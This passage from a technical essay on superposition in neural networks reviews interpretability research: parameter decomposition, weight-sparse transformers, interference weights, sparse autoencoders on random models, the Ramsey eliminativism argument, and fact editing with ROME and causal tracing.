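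SPD recovered the columns of W more accurately than APD had. The average cosine similarities were 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. But for two other matrices it did not find one component per feature:

| Network | Matrix | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | W | One component per feature | One component per feature |
| The same, with an identity matrix in the middle | W | Failed | One component per feature |
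| The same, with an identity matrix in the middle | Identity matrix | Failed | Two pieces, needed on almost every input |
| 100 functions in 50 neurons | Weights into the neurons | One component per function | One component per function |
| 100 functions in 50 neurons | Weights out of the neurons | Roughly one component per function | 50 pieces that act as one component |

The identity matrix is the clearest case of shared storage in these experiments. Like the simplest version of the handwritten copying network, it passes two superposed activations from one part of the network to the next unchanged, and all five features use its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues expected it to split into two pieces rather than five, because a rank-two matrix needs only two and splitting it further would not make the pieces any less active. A single network can thus have separate weights where features enter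 a packed layer and shared weights where they pass between packed layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the identity matrix themselves, so the sharing did not arise from training.

APD and SPD decomposed the output weights of the 50 neurons differently. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's decomposition was wrong because of a poor choice for the number of active components. SPD is also sensitive to its settings. When they penalised importance too heavily, SPD split the output weights into roughly one piece per function but reproduced the network's output less accurately.

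The disagreement also reflects different criteria for separate storage. If only the weights that write to one function's output are deleted, that function fails and the others should barely change, so the output weights are nearly separable by this test. SPD instead looks for the weights the network needs to reproduce its output on a particular input, including its errors. Because the network has no final ReLU to remove interference, the weights for an inactive function still add a small error to the output, and deleting them changes it. This is probably why SPD treats the output weights as one component.

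### Whether the 50 neurons computed 100 functions

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that a network used to test APD and SPD does not compute more functions than it has neurons. The tests were meant to show that decomposition works on a network that does.

The 100 random input directions in the residual stream are not exactly at right angles, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for the others before the neurons do anything. The neurons can reduce the error by correcting this leakage. In effect, they learn the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

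Bhagat and colleagues compared the network with a naive solution that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so the average over all 100 is about 0.083. The original network had a lower loss than this, which suggested superposition. But without the mixing matrix, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than the naive solution. When a network trained with the matrix was trained further without it, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. With random mixing matrices, the advantage over the naive solution grew as the entries got larger, up to a limit.

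The critique leaves intact the finding that the input weights split into 100 components, but it removes the reason for thinking that each component carries out one of 100 superposed ReLU computations. The decomposition therefore provides little evidence about whether such computations would use separate weights.

A modified task does seem to produce them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. This penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the functions raises the loss more. The network trained on squared errors still learned 50 functions and ignored the rest, while the one trained on fourth powers learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than the naive solution's.

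The trained network gives each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of ten to twelve features. The weights from a feature to its own neurons average 0.34, while its weights to other neurons average −0.02. To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature whose code had the same number of neurons. In every case, the second feature's output was the strongest, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature.

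In the simplest version of this network, each feature has its own input and output unit. The network's neurons are polysemantic and its hidden layer is superposed, but each weight is used for only one feature, as in the six-feature network. The features still influence one another's weights during training. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, so the best readout for one feature depends on the codes of all the others. After training, however, deleting a feature's input and output weights does not change the other features' weights.

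Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try parameter decomposition on this network. A harder test would be a trained weight matrix between two layers that both hold features in superposition, where each feature no longer has its own column or row. They leave open whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers and bottlenecks.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

The 2022 experiments explained polysemantic neurons as a response to limited space. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), showed that they can also arise by accident when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens the overlap. Lecomte and colleagues found that either noise in the neurons or a regularisation penalty that encourages sparse activity can cause this.

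The accident need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would have two or more features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the mathematical result as a constant fraction of collisions that can persist even when neurons outnumber features.

These neurons are polysemantic without activation superposition. They also do not require features to share weights, because two features that use the same neuron can still have separate weights into and out of it.

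According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), later work by Wu and colleagues tracked how polysemanticity emerges during training. The paper also notes that, in language, a neuron that responds to several meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word itself, and that earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. Artificial features avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter decides what counts as one feature.

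### Features chosen in advance

A network trained on known features may not represent each one separately. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that always occurred together. When the features were too common for much superposition, the network represented each pair with one direction, roughly the sum of the two features, and discarded the difference between them. Counting the original features would therefore give twice the number that the network represented.

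Most of the experiments use independent features, but features in real data often occur together. Networks tend to place features that often occur together at right angles and let those that rarely do interfere. Olah and colleagues tested two groups of 100 features, where the two groups were never active at the same time. The interference weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. The interference in their simplest network may therefore look random partly because its features were independent.

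Experiments with known features also don't show how hard it is to find unknown ones. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse three features arranged 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a basic sparse autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of them. Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible when features are extremely sparse, but not in general. Researchers can detect such errors in a toy network by comparing the recovered strengths with the true ones, but in a trained language model the autoencoder's output may be the only list of features available.

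The toy networks also have far fewer features, between three and 400. Olah and colleagues report using tens of millions for language models and worry that they may eventually need billions. With ten million features in each of two layers, there are 100 trillion virtual weights between them, too many to test by removing one at a time.

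## Evidence from trained language models

In the small networks, the features were known, and the wiring mostly determined which of them could share a weight. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the features, and any feature that passes through a weight matrix can use any weight in that matrix. Some researchers therefore train a model with restricted weights and check whether its activations change too. Others measure a trained model without changing it.

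Interventions mainly provide evidence about correlation, because they show whether activations tend to change with the weights. A trained model can provide one of the four examples needed to show logical independence, but only if someone establishes, for a stated list of features and items, whether superposition is present in its activations and whether it is present in its weights. The model cannot show how often that combination occurs.

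### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many channels.

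They compared the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. They could remove individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel. They removed a part by freezing it at its average activation over the training data. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

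In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these two neurons and the head's two channels and the rest of the network.

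Weights can be sparse without being separable. Half the weights in the fruit memory were zero, yet its two fruits shared all 16 weights. A small circuit also doesn't necessarily share a smaller fraction of its connections than a large one, because a sparse model has fewer weights available. Two circuits of 100 connections, placed at random among 10,000 nonzero weights, would share one connection on average, or 1% of each circuit. Two circuits of 1,600 connections among 160,000 nonzero weights would share 16, which is also 1%. Circuit size is therefore only indirect evidence about shared storage, and a direct test would count how many tasks each connection serves.

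### What happened to the activations

Activations in the residual stream became sparser as the weights did. Residual activations are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their sparsity by kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a quantity is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A channel that is zero on 99% of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 100.

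But they had also restricted the activations, generally letting only a quarter of the values be nonzero at each neuron, attention channel and residual read or write. When they varied this restriction while holding the model's size and number of nonzero weights fixed, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction loss, but too much made it worse. The small circuits are therefore partly due to the restriction on activations, not to weight sparsity alone.

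Weight sparsity is a more likely cause of the rise in kurtosis than the restriction. The restriction did not apply directly to the residual stream, and it stayed at one in four, so it would not by itself produce a trend. The same tests also suggested that sparse weights let a model keep more units active before its features become polysemantic. However, sparser weights also made the predictions of models of a given size worse, and another possible explanation is that models that predict worse represent fewer features.

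High kurtosis does not rule out activation superposition either. Take the handwritten code with 1,000 features, 100 neurons and five neurons per feature. If exactly one feature is present in each input and all features are equally common, each neuron is inactive on 95% of inputs. Its kurtosis is then about 18, although it responds to 50 features. Kurtosis measures how inactive individual units are, which is closer to polysemanticity than to the number of features in the layer.

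Gao and colleagues also checked what individual units responded to over the whole pretraining data, and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic. Their example, which they say they chose for its clarity, is a unit that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Even this unit is monosemantic only if "type of quotation" counts as one feature. If the two types are separate features, they occupy opposite directions in one dimension, as in the simplest form of superposition in the toy models.

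In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several units that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. A little superposition across small groups of units may be useful even when weights are scarce, or the models may have been too narrow to avoid it, since they had thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. If the first explanation is right, sparse weights and superposed activations can coexist in a trained transformer. This would not disprove the claim that activation superposition implies shared storage, because no one has shown that each of those sparse weights serves a single item.

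Two other design choices complicate the comparison. The models included a dense table that records which token (a word or word fragment) tends to follow which. It has a separate entry for every pair of tokens, or about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048. This design stores a large class of items separately, so the sparse weights don't have to store them. The models also had unusually small attention heads, which Gao and colleagues thought, on anecdotal evidence, made the heads more monosemantic.

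### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so almost no one will train a practical model this way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that both models represent the same property, the sparse one on a single channel and the dense one as a direction across many. If so, restricting the weights may mostly affect how well features line up with individual units.

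Simpler circuits also do not require sparse weights. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to make their attention sparse. The models kept about 0.4% of their attention connections, which link positions in a text, and retained their original loss. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. A small circuit may therefore reflect sparse communication between positions, so its size alone does not show how the weights store information.

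### Pruned circuits that differ from the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not reflect how the full model worked.

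One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that English does not follow. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten units. Removing parts of a model can therefore create a behaviour that the model did not have.

Other circuits did a real task in the wrong way. In one task, the correct pronoun matches the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gives the correct answer. On prompts whose names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. In another circuit, an attention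 head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, whereas in the full model it had focused on the name. Some units also changed meaning, including one that was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned one.

Part of the explanation is normalisation, which rescales the activations before the model makes its prediction. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few units can then have the effect that many had before. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale did not solve the problem, because the circuits then generalised better in one model but worse in another.

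Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training. This mostly weakens the 16-fold figure as evidence about the relation between weights and activations, because that figure depends on pruning and the rise in kurtosis does not. There is still moderate evidence that sparse weights push a model towards sparser and more monosemantic units, but very little evidence about whether the weights of such models store items separately.

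### Interference in a one-layer model

The clearest observations come from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They then calculated the virtual weights between all of its interpretable parts: tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. A logit is the model's output score for one possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

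The features for the layer's neurons come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to predict the neurons' combined output from their input through 4,096 sparsely active features. Attention adds further virtual weights, because each of the four heads can link any token or position to any other. There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 for each stored parameter.

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. For a weight w from a token to a logit, they estimate this as

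½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the candidate. Suppose a token makes up one in 1,000 of the tokens in a text. A weight of 2 to a candidate with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.0004. A weight of 4 to a candidate with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness about 500 times lower, although the weight is twice as large. A vote for an implausible candidate hardly matters, because other parts of the model outvote it.

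The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in loss when one removes it. Where the source token is present, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)), plus w if the candidate really does come next.

Removing the weight of 2 raises the loss by about 1.7 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) when the candidate comes next and lowers it by about 0.3 nats when it does not. If the candidate comes next 30% of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.3 nats on average, so the weight is helpful. The same weight can thus help on some texts and hurt on others, and measuring its average effect takes a lot of data.

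Turner, Wu and Batson's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitals in some of the training text. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The direct connection from "IN" to the logits has its largest virtual weight on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For a positive weight to a candidate that never comes next, the formula reduces to the logarithm, which is always negative, so removing the weight lowers the loss whenever the weight has any effect. That effect is also small in practice, with an effectiveness about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

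This example matters because the vocabulary defines the units at both ends of the connection, so no one has to estimate them. An apparent interference weight between two autoencoder features could come from an error in the features, such as one that mixes two concepts. The weight from "IN" to "utions" cannot be explained this way. According to Turner, Wu and Batson, there is no reason it would be large if one trained the virtual weights directly instead of passing them through 256 dimensions.

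If tokens are the features, the input to the model's residual stream represents 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, which is activation superposition. If the items in superposition are instead the connections from one token to the next, the connections from "IN" to all 4,096 logits share the 256 numbers that represent "IN". Changing one of these numbers to weaken the connection to "utions" would also change the connections to other tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson note that removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

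This trained language model has both activation superposition and shared storage, which is one of the four combinations. We can't tell from a single model whether the two are correlated. The designers also gave 4,096 tokens only 256 dimensions, which limited the combinations training could produce. Whether storage is shared also depends on what we count as an item. If whole tokens are the items, each has its own row of input weights and column of output weights, so those two matrices have no shared storage.

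### How much of the model is interference

Most virtual weights could be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. Size is an unreliable guide because large weights can be useful or useless. A feature for Chinese text had helpful connections among its largest weights, while the largest weights of a feature for French and other European languages were unhelpful connections to Arabic script.

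Many of the removable 70% of virtual weights must be slightly useful rather than pure interference, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 were helpful on average. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that just 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights, and 13.6% account for 99%. In their sample, the total benefit was about 13 times the total harm. Interference is common but weak, and training seems to have done little to remove errors that barely affect the output.

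Even 2.4% of the 331 million virtual weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of stored parameters. If each of those connections is an item, there are too few parameters for each item to have its own, so some parameters must be used for several items. This holds whether the remaining virtual weights are harmful or merely useless.

The conclusion that there are more items than parameters depends on counting each connection as a separate item. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better description would need fewer connections. For example, the model might first sort tokens by language or part of speech and then apply a few rules to each group. A thousand connections that follow from one such rule might count as a single item, and the number of items could then fall below the number of parameters. They leave the search for such a description to future work.

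### Features in random transformers

Most evidence for activation superposition in larger models comes from sparse autoencoders, but the number of features they return depends heavily on the number requested. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features.

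Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such features depend on training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in others they randomised everything except the trained token embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each version.

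To score the features automatically, one language model writes an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activate it. A model then sees texts with some tokens marked and judges from the explanation whether the marks are in the right places. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. In a control where each token received a new random embedding at every appearance, the scores were close to chance. The method therefore detects some structure, but that structure need not have come from training.

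In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models, and claim only that the usual scores miss the difference.

Linear algebra explains part of the result. An input in superposition has the form x = Dz, where z is a long list of sparse features and D packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is another packed version of the same features. Random weights can therefore preserve superposition without any training. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with ReLUs makes its input look sparser even if the input had no such structure. They leave open which effect matters more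 in transformers.

Random transformers are a weak example of activation superposition without shared storage, even though their random weights store no learned items. A high autoencoder score does not establish that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If a feature has to affect what the network does about a concept, as Barez and colleagues require, a random transformer that predicts text very badly may have few features or none. Its weights are also far from separable in any ordinary sense, because altering one of them changes the signals from many tokens. Handwritten networks are a less doubtful example of activation superposition without shared storage.

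The result is a stronger objection to claims of correlation. A survey might use autoencoder scores to measure activation superposition and compare them with some property of the weights across many models. It could give random and trained models similar scores even though their weights share only their mean and variance. Templeton and colleagues have stronger evidence, because changing the features they found also changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

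### Decomposing the weights of a language model

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that each carry out one mechanism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, using a method they call VPD. VPD searches for the combinations of unneeded components whose removal would do the most damage, whereas the earlier SPD removed random combinations. This addresses a weakness like the one Drori found in pruned circuits, where a convenient choice of deletions can make a wrong explanation look right.

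VPD can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can find mechanisms that act on superposed features. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces usually had a clear role and that, in attention layers, they typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used their account of the weights to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

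These findings suggest that a language model's mechanisms are at least partly separable. They do not show that its stored weights are separable too, because thousands of pieces can overlap in the same entries of a matrix, as in the cherry and walnut example. The VPD results are therefore consistent with items sharing weights but remaining separable.

The method also works only where different inputs use different mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. A comment on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would struggle with many circuits in one layer that are all active at every position of every text. SPD likewise did not split the toy model's identity matrix, which all the features used, into a separate piece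 for each feature.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for use on larger models, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report otherwise. They tested VPD against their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. A language model was shown five examples, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick out the other one. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, it chose correctly 62% of the time with ASPD's components and 20% with VPD's, the same as guessing. VPD's components for that matrix also tended to be active on the same tokens as one another, with an average overlap of 0.44 against 0.03 for ASPD. The comparison was made by the designers of a rival method, who applied VPD to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and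 colleagues decomposed a whole model.

Cao and colleagues object more generally that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which is right. Their method, ASPD, addresses this by using the activations. It learns activation features and weight components together, with exactly one component for each feature, and a component is used only when its feature is active.

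ASPD is unsuitable as evidence that superposed activations and superposed weights occur together, because it imposes the match in advance. It also drops VPD's requirement that the components add up to the original weights. Its components must instead reproduce what the matrix does to the activations that occur in practice, which many different matrices could do. Testing the link between the two kinds of superposition would require decomposing the weights and the activations separately and then comparing the results. Cao and colleagues do part of this when they compare ASPD's components with features from an independently trained autoencoder. But they check whether a component and the feature it most affects have similar meanings, not whether different features share the same stored weights.

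## Whether single facts can be picked out of shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, their network of 16 propositions, to argue that if human memory works as Network A does, then people have no beliefs. This conclusion is a form of eliminativism, the thesis that some kind of thing in a common-sense or scientific theory does not exist. In 1990 they thought it was too early to say whether such models of memory were right, and they noted that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can use the argument against connectionism instead.

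The argument starts from shared storage. Findings about activations and findings about weights therefore bear on it differently.

### What a belief would have to be

Scientists who replace a theory sometimes keep the things it described and sometimes conclude that those things don't exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, but he still accepted that there were planets. Chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance supposed to escape from burning things, did not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues concede that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, so the verdict is a judgment call. They therefore try to show that nothing in a network like theirs resembles a belief.

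Common sense holds that beliefs have meanings, that they cause actions and other beliefs, and that they are discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues call this combination propositional modularity. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claimed to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, common sense holds that he may have inferred it from both of these beliefs, or from just one, with the other playing no part in the inference.

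Ramsey and colleagues argue that in some networks it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" helped to cause a particular output. Their argument covers only networks that spread information widely over their weights and biases and whose hidden units have no easy symbolic interpretation. The network must also be a model of cognition itself. If it described only the hardware on which some sentence-like memory runs, the sentences could still be beliefs.

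### Adding a seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to any single proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues also concluded from this that the indefinitely many networks that could store the proposition that dogs have fur share no feature that connectionist theory can describe. Common sense, by contrast, treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a description that supports general laws about the people it fits.

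The widespread differences between A and B do not show where the seventeenth proposition is stored, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would probably also differ throughout their weights.

Adding a proposition to such a network usually means adjusting weights that already store the others, but "Fish have eggs" can be added to Network A without doing so. Each input is a string of 16 zeros and ones, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, while the codes for all seven original properties begin with 0. The ninth input unit, which takes the first property digit, is therefore off for all 16 original propositions, so its four weights into the hidden units don't affect them. One could set those four weights so that "Fish have eggs" produces exactly the same hidden activations as "Dogs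 have fur". Network A would then output "true" for the new proposition, and its outputs for the other 16 would not change. Restoring the four weights to their old values would remove the new proposition.

The same four weights would also affect the output for "Dogs have eggs", so they store information about eggs in general as much as a fact about fish. The edit leaves the original 16 propositions as entangled as before. But it shows that a network with mostly shared weights can store one proposition discretely, and that whether it does can depend on how the proposition was added.

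### Activation patterns and dispositions

A critic could look for discrete beliefs in the hidden activations instead. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reject this proposal because people keep beliefs while not thinking about them. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without having thought about it today. A person also has a great many beliefs at once, but a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

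The same reply works against monosemantic features. Suppose researchers found a direction in a language model that was active exactly when the model was using the fact that dogs have fur. This would be an interpretable state with its own effects, but it would disappear when the input changed. So monosemantic activations alone cannot be beliefs in the required sense, because something in the weights has to persist. The fruit memory shows that weights can be shared even when every unit is monosemantic.

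One could instead identify the belief with a disposition to produce the activation pattern. Network A is disposed to produce its "Dogs have fur" pattern even when it is processing something else, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions persist, but object that the states underlying them are functionally inseparable, so one cannot be idle while another is active.

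But that claim is about weights, and it is false for some networks. In the six-feature network, one can remove the disposition to report one feature without removing the dispositions to report the other five, because the features share no weights.

Dispositions can sometimes be separated even when they share weights. The fruit memory's weights are the sum of a cherry term and a walnut term. When the input is a cherry, the walnut term contributes nothing, even though every weight it uses is active, because the two inputs are at right angles. The inputs for fresh and freeze-dried cherries overlap, so under the Hebb rule the freeze-dried term is partly active in the response to a fresh cherry. Whether a particular disposition is active in a response, a question that Ramsey and colleagues consider meaningless, therefore has a definite answer here, though sometimes the answer is a matter of degree.

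In a 1994 reply, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample to the same step, the inference that if shared connections are active, everything stored in them must be active too.

Clark's reply used cluster analysis, which groups a network's activation patterns by similarity. Networks with different weights can produce similar groups, so they can have something in common. This helps with the complaint about general laws, but the shared description is only of activations, so it does not supply a lasting state.

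Smolensky argued in 1995 that connectionist theory does have lawlike descriptions of belief. A network without a hidden layer shows how weights could provide one. It outputs "true" for a proposition when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The weight settings that meet this condition fill the region on one side of a flat boundary in weight space. All networks in that region share a lasting property, and one network can be in many such regions at once. However, being in the region is only a disposition. Saying whether the stored proposition was active on a given occasion also requires a way to divide up the weights.

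### Writing one fact into a language model

Language models allow a practical version of the test, in which researchers try to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
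2. It receives the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction.
3. It receives the noisy prompt again, but with one internal activation restored to its value from the first run.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that activation matters. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect came from the feedforward blocks in the middle layers. Each block has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them and processes each position in the text separately.

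Meng and colleagues then treated the second matrix of one such block as an associative memory, like the one for fruits. The activation that enters the matrix is the key, and the output is the value. Their editing method, ROME, computes a key for the subject by averaging its activations over texts with different openings. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces the matrix W with

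W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the key, v is the new value, and C is estimated from products kkᵀ of keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one. It makes the output for k exactly v while changing the outputs for the sampled keys as little as possible, measured by squared error.

For a two-dimensional example of what C does, suppose a memory has the overlapping keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). Summing each key's outer product with itself gives C = [2 1; 1 1], and for the first key C⁻¹k is (1, −1). This vector's dot product is 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so the edit changes the first key's value but not the second's. The exact deletion of one of two similar cherries worked the same way.

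If the memory also has the key (0, 1), C becomes [2 1; 1 2]. Changing the first value by δ now changes the second by ½δ and the third by −½δ. The second key is the sum of the other two, so no change to the weights could alter the first value alone.

ROME also does not pick out single facts. Its key depends on the subject, so the Space Needle's city, height and architect all have roughly the same key. An edit that changes the city has to fit the new city into one value vector with everything else the block supplies about the building. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It develops a method for editing several facts about the same subject, and reports that the method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

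### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default for that model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

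Hase and colleagues found that in every layer they tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the greatest possible rise in the new answer's probability. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates over several others, and that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to store it.

They also tried to erase facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, but tracing was hardly more useful. Erasing an answer to one prompt is easier than unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, because other prompts may still bring out the knowledge.

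The mismatch arises partly because tracing restores activations, while ROME changes weights. Tracing shows where information about the Space Needle passes while the model processes one prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights can redirect the answer. Neither identifies the weights that stored the original fact. A successful edit may leave those weights in place and override them, just as the added weights in the copying network blocked a feature without removing what stored it. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence for the discrete stored states that Ramsey and colleagues deny.

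### Overlapping keys

By 2024 it was clear that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can add many facts across several layers, ruined a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, blamed overlap between keys. They showed that after n edits the value of an unrelated fact with key kⱼ has shifted by

Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

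and δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own value. In the example with three keys, p is ½ and −½ for an edit to the first.

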